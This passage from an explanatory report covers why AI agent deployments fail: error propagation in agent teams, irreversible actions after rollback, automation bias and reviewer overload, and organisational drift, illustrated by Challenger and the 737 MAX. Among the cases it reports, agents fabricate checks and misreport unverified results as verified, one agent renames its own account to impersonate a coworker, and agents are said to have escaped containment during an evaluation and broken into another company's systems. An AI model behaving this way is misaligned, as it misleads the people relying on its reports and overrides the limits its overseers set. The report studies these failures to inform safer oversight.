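The scores also become outdated quickly. GPT 4o, from November 2024, ended at 14.7, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, ended at 71.5. Newer models may well do better, so the 25% figure should not be treated as a fixed property of AI. The difference between short and long trials seems more likely to last.

### Where errors enter and why they survive

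DELEGATE-52 measures damage at the end of each round trip but doesn't follow errors from their source. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, followed errors through 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. Most of the tasks were research questions, such as finding gyms near a given place. For each run, they looked for the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the final failure.

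In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 20-step task, that would put the error at about step four and leave about 13 steps in which the agents build on it.

The most common type of error, in 42% of runs, was a wrong decision by an agent that had the information to make the right one. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it never carried out. In 11%, an agent misread or ignored its observations.

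In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the evidence reached an agent but changed nothing. Usually the agent never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Noticing a problem did not fix it either. In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, and the agents typically responded by making a new plan. But the new plan usually kept the false assumption behind the old one, so the agents went wrong again in a slightly different way.

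These percentages should be read with care because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, which excludes any run where an agent repaired its error and finished the task. The finding that no response fully removed an error is therefore close to inevitable, and it doesn't show that agents never correct themselves. The study contains some evidence that they do. In 11 runs, the researchers placed the fatal error later than human labellers had, mostly because the agents had repaired the mistake the labellers picked and then failed because of another one.

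An AI model, Anthropic's Claude, also did the annotation, and the researchers have no measure of how often people would agree with it. They compared its answers with the earlier human labels, which marked the step whose correction would have saved the run, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. Hindsight may also be a problem, since evidence looks more obvious to an annotator who already knows that the run failed. The 72% suggests that many failures were avoidable with information already at hand, but it is not a precise rate.

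One result doesn't depend on the annotation, because the researchers found it by searching the raw text of 58 runs of one system. In 26 of the runs, a content filter at the model's provider had crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the program that ran the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Most of the original labels named one of the other agents as the cause. Testing each agent separately would never reveal this fault, and *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) calls for tests that cover whole runs.

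### Do teams of agents make errors worse?

Organisations often try to improve reliability by using several agents. In principle, one agent can catch another's mistakes, but it can also pass them on.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same total computing budget. In an "independent" team, the agents work separately and a final step combines their answers without comparing them. In a "centralised" team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results. The paper became known for finding that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4.

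A 2026 revision of the paper keeps both numbers but defines them as a "trace-level" measure of the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the agents' text output, rather than as error rates. It also defines a more familiar ratio, the team's task failure rate divided by the single agent's, and puts it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates give a similar ratio. Single agents completed 46.6% of tasks and independent teams 37.0%, so the teams' failure rate was 1.18 times the single agents' (63.0% against 53.4%). Centralised teams completed 46.3%, practically the same as single agents.

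The figure of 17.2 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Agents in an independent team don't send each other messages, and the paper reports no coordination failures for them. Their total overhead was only 58% more than a single agent's. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification factor by itself did not significantly predict success (p = 0.658). The figure is not a sound basis for estimating how many more wrong decisions an organisation will make.

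The type of task mattered far more than any general amplification. On financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a company at the same time, centralised teams scored 63% against 35% for single agents. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, where each action depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and independent teams scored 17% against the single agent's 57%. Part of the loss came from the shared budget, because effort spent on messages left less for the task. A benefits claim combines both kinds of work, because an agent can collect wage and housing data separately but has to calculate the payment step by step.

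In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach by planting errors. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with an added error, such as a false statement, and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. From this they estimated how strongly each agent responds to an error it receives.

The responses can then be combined along the chain. In the simplest case, each agent has a single number m, the share of a change that it passes on, and a planted error of size z reaches the end of a three-agent chain with size m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × z. An eighth of the error is left if each agent passes on half, while the error grows by 73% if each agent enlarges it by 20%. The actual method replaces each number with a grid of numbers, because it follows four types of error and one type can turn into another. It also adds up the error that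 reaches the same agent by different routes.

This method predicted fairly well which set-ups would be most sensitive. The correlation between its predicted ranking and the measured one was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.47 for a method that ignored the steps in between. It was only slightly better than that method at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. An organisation could perhaps use such a method to decide which agent to check first, but not to forecast its losses. The study also tested only Qwen models and only deliberately planted errors, and AI models did the scoring.

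The study's clearest result is that errors did more damage when they entered through material that all the agents shared. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average when the planted error was in shared material, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The largest model was the most accurate on clean material but still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared material was wrong. In the benefits office, the payroll file is shared material. Three agents that read the doubled wages from it can all agree and still be wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence unless at least one of them uses a different source.

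### Why rewinding the agent doesn't undo its actions

Software that runs AI agents often saves checkpoints of their state, including the plan, notes and results so far. If something goes wrong, the software can restore an earlier checkpoint and let the agent try again, but this repairs only what is inside the checkpoint.

Suppose the benefits agent saves its state at step 10, tells the bank to pay a household £400 at step 11 and crashes at step 12. The software restores the state from step 10, which has no record of the payment, so the agent sends the instruction again and the household gets £800. Wang and colleagues cite research that found this weakness in current systems, including repeated payments.

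Ordinary payment software guards against duplicates by attaching a unique key to each request, and the bank ignores a second request with the same key. An agent can defeat this protection because its model writes the request from scratch each time. If the software derives the key from the wording or the amount, a slightly different second request gets a different key, and the bank treats it as new. Wang and colleagues add that the software around agents often doesn't record which actions have already taken effect in other systems.

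An action outside the office's own systems can be impossible to undo, even with a perfect record of what happened. The bank can return a payment only if the money is still there. The office can correct a false debt letter, but the household may already have borrowed money to pay. A deleted file can be restored only if somebody else kept a copy. In each case the office needs another organisation to act in its own system, and that organisation may refuse, charge for it or take weeks. Staged release and tested ways to undo an action therefore matter more for agents than for systems that only give advice.

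Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have let it start again but would not have corrected the account name.

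Restoring a checkpoint doesn't always fix a failure, even when the agent hasn't changed any outside system. Wang and colleagues judged that going back to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have gone wrong again. None of the 95 runs changed a system outside the test, because the tasks took place in closed environments. Restored checkpoints would probably repair a smaller share of failures in an office whose agents send payments and debt notices, but the study can't show how much smaller.

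## Why do human reviewers stop catching the errors?

Organisations often can't undo what an AI agent has done, so many have a person approve the work first. How much this helps depends on how many errors the person catches. In the office that makes a million decisions a year, the annual loss would rise from £200,000 to £1.4 million if caseworkers missed 70% of the errors instead of 10%, even if each repair cost no more.

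Reviewers miss errors for four main reasons. Automation bias leads them to accept outputs they would otherwise question. A large volume of cases tires them and leaves little time for each one. Relying on the system weakens the skills they need to check it. And some reviewers are responsible for decisions they don't have the time to check or the authority to refuse.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave an early account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was about automated industrial control equipment, not AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline, leaving the operator least prepared to step in when it matters most. The paper argues that the same is now happening to people who supervise AI agents.

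### Accepting wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each in a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

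| Readers | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

These percentages don't measure what radiologists miss in a hospital, because the AI was simulated, no patient's care depended on the answers, and its 30% error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the medical evidence, concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but not how large the effect is in routine screening. The effect there could be larger or smaller, since frequent errors may have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be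 at work, while the lack of consequences may have made them less careful.

A missing warning can mislead people too. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

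The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites a larger experiment as evidence that people correct AI less often when correcting it takes effort. For this experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the figures but labelled them as AI suggestions. Some participants only had to mark the wrong figures, while others also had to type in the right ones.

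The people who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Their overall accuracy was still slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. The benefits office created a similar burden when it made caseworkers type a reason for changing an estimate. This rule may let more errors through, but it may also stop caseworkers from changing correct estimates.

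The type of error made a much bigger difference. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table. They caught only 31% of errors that they could not recognise without understanding the reporting rules. The doubled wages in the payroll example would probably fall into this last group, because the total matches the file and a caseworker would have to know that the file can contain both an original record and its correction.

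People also misuse AI advice by rejecting it when it is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the cadets' rate of automation bias was less than half the public's. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers seven studies in which experts did tasks that matched their real work. Three found weak evidence of automation bias and four found none. Results from online volunteers may therefore overstate automation bias among professionals, although Dratsch's experiment did find it in radiologists reading mammograms.

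### When a full check becomes a glance

A manager can work out how much time reviewers have with one sum:

minutes per case = reviewers × minutes each has available ÷ cases

The first benefits office assesses 50,000 households a month, or about 2,500 each working day. Suppose each caseworker has 360 minutes a day for checking and needs 15 minutes to redo a calculation properly.

| Caseworkers | Time per case | Cases they could check fully each day |
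|---|---|---|
| 125 | 18 minutes | All 2,500 |
| 56 | 8 minutes | 1,344 (54%) |
| 10 | 86 seconds | 240 (10%) |
| 5 | 43 seconds | 120 (5%) |

The first row matches the office's original target of 20 files a day, and the second matches the later target of 45. With fewer than about 104 caseworkers, the office can't fully check every case, so caseworkers can either check some cases properly or glance at all of them. With five caseworkers, each case gets 43 seconds. Beck's participants spent an average of 48 seconds checking a single figure in each of the last seven tables, and still got about a third of their answers wrong.

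Correcting errors also takes time. If 1% of the estimates are wrong and each takes an hour to correct, the resulting 25 errors a day would occupy more than four caseworkers. A team of five would have less than one person's time left to check all 2,500 cases.

The sum is also correct only if people stay equally alert all day. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's steps stop paying close attention to them. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler had a similar habit of pressing the key to proceed. The problem is probably worse when errors are rare. A caseworker who handles 45 files a day at a 1% error rate meets a wrong estimate about once every two days, so a file approved without being read is nearly always correct.

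It is less clear whether time pressure increases automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, notes conflicting findings and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. But a caseworker with 43 seconds can't redo a 15-minute calculation, however sceptical they are.

### Losing the skill to check

The main direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

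The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or work without it. Sánchez points out that the season, the mix of patients or a longer trend could explain some or all of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

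Budzyń and Romańczyk defended the finding in an interview in The Hospitalist, saying that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the link with AI also held in an analysis that included patients' age and sex. This makes it less likely that one struggling centre or a younger group of patients produced the result. A change that affected all four centres at once could still explain it, and three months is too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts.

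Doctors find more adenomas when the AI is on. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) reports a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. A hospital could therefore gain overall even if its doctors became worse at working alone. That loss of skill would matter when the system was unavailable, and perhaps when it missed something. However, the Polish study didn't test whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

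### Responsible but unable to refuse

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of supervising AI agents now falls almost entirely on users. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell people to double-check, but the tools rarely give them a practical way to do it. Users also have to judge whether each step is safe and what it might lead to while doing their own work.

In the benefits office, a caseworker who spends an hour correcting one estimate falls about seven files behind the daily target. If the office measures only files closed, it penalises the careful caseworker and rewards the one who approves everything. The office records a person's approval for every decision, which may look like the human oversight some laws require. But the caseworker can't lower the target or pause the system, so the approval mainly determines who gets blamed for errors.

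The evidence for this mechanism is more argument than experiment. Some studies suggest that motivating or training reviewers isn't enough. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but their accuracy did not improve. However, the bonus was only 75p, and the task may have been too hard. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped without fully protecting them.

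### Twice as much code, with less human review

The strongest evidence against a simple story of decline comes from a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling developers' output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company merges them.

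The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Total volume grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

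Even so, the usual signs of trouble did not appear. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted an earlier change also fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality because the review process had changed. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, and they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. The company had also replaced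 much of its human review with automated review, so the study doesn't show what happens when work goes unchecked.

The study also suggests that reviewers ran out of time more than they lost interest. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

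Research on other software projects is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents received more comments on average than those written by people. By contrast, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source changes made by a person working with AI had no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found, across 224 organisations, that human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen for every type of change, including changes with no detectable AI involvement. A general shortage of time would explain this decline better than special trust in AI-written code.

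### When review works

Human review of AI can work well. In the MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it), so the lighter workload did not seem to lead to more missed cancers. The trial did not measure deaths.

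Open-ended diagnosis gave a different result. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the two trials differ because the AI's output was harder to check in the second. A radiologist can look at the spot the system marked, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Neither trial tested this explanation, but it fits Beck's finding that people caught most copying errors but few conceptual ones.

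Reviewers also need to know the work. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written breast-imaging cases with right or wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. Junior trainees recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced trainees scored 90.7% and 89.3%. The study had only ten people in each group and used no real images, so it is weaker evidence than the large difference suggests. Wrong AI suggestions also often misled even the most experienced readers in Dratsch's study.

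For the benefits office, these findings favour giving experienced caseworkers fewer cases and showing them the payslips and last month's total next to each estimate. Mitchell and colleagues propose further measures:

- Reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's.
- They take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- Nobody reviews work that they would benefit from approving.
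- The organisation plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

Mitchell and colleagues base these proposals on earlier research but have not tested them together, and they note early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Planted errors are especially useful because a falling number of corrections could mean either that the AI has improved or that caseworkers have stopped looking. If the office planted 100 wrong estimates a month, it could see whether the number caught was falling, for example from 90 towards 60. Any that caseworkers approved would be withdrawn before they affected a payment.

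## Why do organisations miss the danger, and why is it hard to withdraw?

An organisation can have plenty of evidence that its safeguards are failing and still carry on as before. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described one way this happens, the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a safety standard, nothing terrible follows, and after a while the departure seems normal. Her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger popularised the term, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. A rubber seal failed, so the case is useful for understanding how people judged a risk, but not for understanding software or AI.

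### How seal damage became acceptable

Each of the shuttle's booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected the gas never to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how the two organisations responded when gas began to reach them.

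| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring on the second flight | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | The second ring could not be relied on as a backup | Changed the joint's safety rating, then waived the rule that required a backup |
| February 1984 | Two more joints had damage | Accepted it, because they calculated a maximum loss of 0.090 inches and a ring missing 0.095 had still sealed in the laboratory |
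| January 1985 | Gas got past primary rings on the coldest launch so far | Called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| June 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup was damaged too | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

The ring found in June 1985 had eroded by nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, explained that the calculation assumed the ring would seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that if the analysis was wrong for this joint, it was suspect for the others as well.

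A launch constraint was meant to hold flights until somebody had fixed the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. Mulloy waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the commission asked why, Thiokol engineer Brian Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

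One of the safety checks added to the damage. Before each flight, staff tested the seals by pumping air into the joints, and the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the seals from the gas. Raising the pressure made the test more dependable but produced more holes. The share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% at the lowest pressure to 88% at the highest. NASA and Thiokol knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure.

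In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why none of this looked alarming at the time. The signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, so engineers concluded that they had solved the problem. Some were weak, because an unusual incident looked like a one-off. Eventually they became routine, and regular damage seemed to show that the machine was behaving as predicted. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, she says NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

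The same could happen at the benefits office. Suppose its caseworkers catch 90% of the planted errors one month, then 80%, then 86%, then 77%. Each figure is close to one the office has already accepted, so no month is an obvious time to stop.

### When the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe

On the evening before the launch, forecasters expected temperatures below freezing. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rings and make them seal too slowly, so they recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. On a conference call, George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said that he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

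Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour. During the break, one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When they came back, they recommended launching. Thiokol normally had to show that a flight was safe, but Lund later told the Presidential Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineer Roger Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and he could hardly prove that the seals would fail when they had held on every previous flight. The Commission also noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative.

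A caseworker who wants to pause the benefits system could face the same demand. If her team no longer calculates payments by hand, she has no figures of her own to show that the system is wrong.

NASA's staff believed that following the rules had made the mission safe, and NASA did halt flights for problems that it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. Vaughan thinks the idea that a few managers knowingly risked other people's lives explains little of what happened that evening. The pressure on Thiokol was real, but it probably worked as well as it did because years of waivers had already made flying with damaged seals the default.

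Vaughan also worked on the investigation into the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 and found much the same history, this time with foam that broke off and struck the shuttle. After Challenger, NASA had set up a safety office but had not given it the direct authority that the commission called for. Safety staff at the space centres still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to oversee.

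### Four mechanisms behind the drift

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares the Challenger disaster with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It identifies four mechanisms in these cases and argues that all four now operate in companies that develop AI.

Production pressure makes safety work look like a delay. NASA had to keep to its schedule partly to secure its yearly funding from Congress. AI developers compete for customers, and the rivalry between the United States and China adds to the pressure.

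False assurance from past success means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. The space shuttle flew 24 times without a loss before the Challenger disaster. Even if each flight had an independent 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still be about a 38% chance (0.96²⁴) of 24 safe flights in a row. Barkett and colleagues argue that each AI model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter tests of the next, even though the next is more capable.

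Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is, without anyone meaning to conceal it. The commission found that the people who decided to launch were unaware of the recent O-ring history, and blamed poor communication. Vaughan, by contrast, says that everyone at NASA knew about the damage, but senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers to tell them how much it mattered. If she is right, sending more reports up the hierarchy would not have helped much, because they would have contained the same reassuring judgement.

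The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, in which a regulator comes to rely on the industry it regulates. Barkett and colleagues think this is perhaps the most advanced of the four in AI, because developers write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed.

Barkett and colleagues' evidence about AI is much weaker than their evidence about the past. They cite researchers who left AI companies and complained that products had taken priority over safety. They also cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into another company's systems, but that failure doesn't show that staff had grown used to ignoring warnings. They concede that their observations also fit organisations learning under difficult conditions, and that people in AI discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or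 Boeing did.

Carlucci and colleagues describe how drift might look in a company that uses AI agents to write code. Exceptions to the permission rules pile up, someone removes alarms that have never caught anything, and the review rules stay the same while the volume of code grows. Each change is reasonable on its own, but together they weaken the controls. Carlucci and colleagues inferred this pattern from public documents and have not observed it in a real company.

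### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX used conventional flight software, not AI, but it shows how a system can gain authority without a matching increase in scrutiny. When Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing chose to modify the 737 because designing a new aircraft would take longer and cost more. If regulators certified the new model as a 737 variant, airlines could also avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots.

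The new, larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when it rose too steeply. According to Barkett and colleagues, MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing expanded the system's authority and made it depend on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. Each change was judged acceptable. By the end, one faulty sensor could make the software force the nose down repeatedly.

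This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The pilots could not override the system in time, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to catch such problems, but Boeing employees acting as its representatives did much of the safety analysis. Delegating this work is reasonable because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, but after decades of mostly successful cooperation, trust in Boeing had replaced independent checks. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns about the certification.

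Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020. The following month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law still allows the FAA to delegate certification, but the agency must approve the individual employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. It must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

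The benefits system also gained authority in steps, so an approval given at the advisory stage would be weak evidence that the agent is safe at later stages. The office would need to repeat the assessment each time it let the system do more.

### What AI developers have not learned

Kroll and colleagues draw on a wider set of disasters and list six lessons that they think AI developers have failed to learn. In their account, developers treat a good score on a standard test as proof of safety, whatever customers use the product for. They reward releases and growth, and their safety reviewers can't veto a launch. Because they believe they are in a race, they are always rushing, and they release trial versions for use as infrastructure. They sideline research on harms, or route it through lawyers and public relations staff. They add filters to a model and assume that the whole product is now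 safe. They also leave the final check to users, who take the blame when it fails.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank shows how an organisation can mishandle unwelcome news. The bank's risk staff ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt its bonds. They responded by changing the assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, as rates rose, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. An organisation that monitors an AI system can make a similar mistake by moving the threshold of an alarm that keeps going off.

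Kroll and colleagues illustrate the problem of blame with an Uber test car that struck and killed a woman in 2018. The automated system had failed to recognise her, but prosecutors charged the safety driver. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the responsibility for a failure of the whole system.

Kroll and colleagues support the six lessons with well-chosen examples, but they do not measure how common each failing is among AI developers. Some developers may have learned several of these lessons and others none.

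### Why it gets harder to switch the system off

If the benefits office does notice that its AI system is going wrong, whether it can withdraw the system depends on how deeply the system is embedded in the office's work.

The benefits office once needed 125 caseworkers to assess 50,000 households a month by hand. As the system took over, most of them left or moved to other work, and ten remain. Nobody updated the guide to the manual procedure when the benefit rules changed, the newest staff have never used it, and the others are out of practice. The housing office began to set rent support from the system's estimates and stopped checking incomes itself. The benefits office also signed a five-year contract with the developer, which stores the case histories in its own format. To leave early, the office would have to pay for the remaining years and pay again to get the records out in a usable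 form.

Ten caseworkers can assess about 4,000 of the 50,000 households a month. If the office switches the system off, it can pay the other 46,000 the same amount as last month. If one in ten of those households has had a change in income, 4,600 payments will be wrong. On this rough calculation, the system would have to misjudge more than 9.2% of all households to do worse, so the office would have a good reason to leave it running even if its error rate rose from 1% to 5%. With 125 caseworkers, the office could have assessed every household without the system, and switched it off as soon as it did worse than the caseworkers.

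Withdrawing the system is also slow. If the office could hire and train ten people a month, it would need nearly a year to rebuild the team, and last month's payments would become less accurate throughout that time. This is called lock-in. The organisation keeps a system it would no longer choose, because it has lost the means to work without it.

The underlying problem, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that a technology is easiest to control before people understand its effects, but they don't understand them until it is widely used. When the benefits system was only advisory, the office could easily have stopped using it but had little evidence of how it would fail. By the time the office has that evidence, the caseworkers have gone. Collingridge advised favouring choices that are easy to correct later, which here would mean keeping a trained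 team and a working manual procedure while the system still seems to be working well.

Somebody also needs the authority to withdraw the system. The published safety frameworks that Carlucci and colleagues reviewed specify who can expand a system's use inside the company, but not who can restrict it.

Organisations do sometimes withdraw AI, as the Department of Veterans Affairs did with four of its high-impact uses. That count doesn't show how much disruption the withdrawals caused, and removing a tool that staff still treat as optional may cause very little. The 737 MAX is a better guide to late withdrawal, because airlines that had planned their schedules around it had to do without it for about 20 months.

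### How often does drift end in disaster?

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which they did because the cases ended in disaster. They acknowledge that such cases can show how drift works but not how often it leads to harm. Suppose 500 organisations drift away from their safety rules and ten of them have a disaster. A researcher who studied only those ten would find drift every time, although 98% of the drifting organisations had no disaster.

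The managers who discussed Challenger's launch made a related mistake. They looked only at the temperatures of flights that had O-ring damage and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission added the flights without damage and found a clear pattern. Heat had damaged the rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalised deviance in every industry it covered, including nuclear power, healthcare and rail, so NASA is less likely to have been a special case. But if drift is that common and disasters are rare, finding drift in an AI company is fairly weak evidence that a disaster is coming.

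High-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, run dangerous systems for long periods with few serious accidents. According to Kroll and colleagues, they treat small irregularities as warnings, value maintenance, have people check each other's work and investigate failures without looking first for someone to blame. Their record suggests that drift is not inevitable, even under pressure and in complex systems.

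But this research has the opposite selection problem, because it starts from organisations that have done well. In 1985 NASA might have counted as one of them, because it had never lost a shuttle, and before every launch it held a formal review in which engineers were expected to challenge each other.

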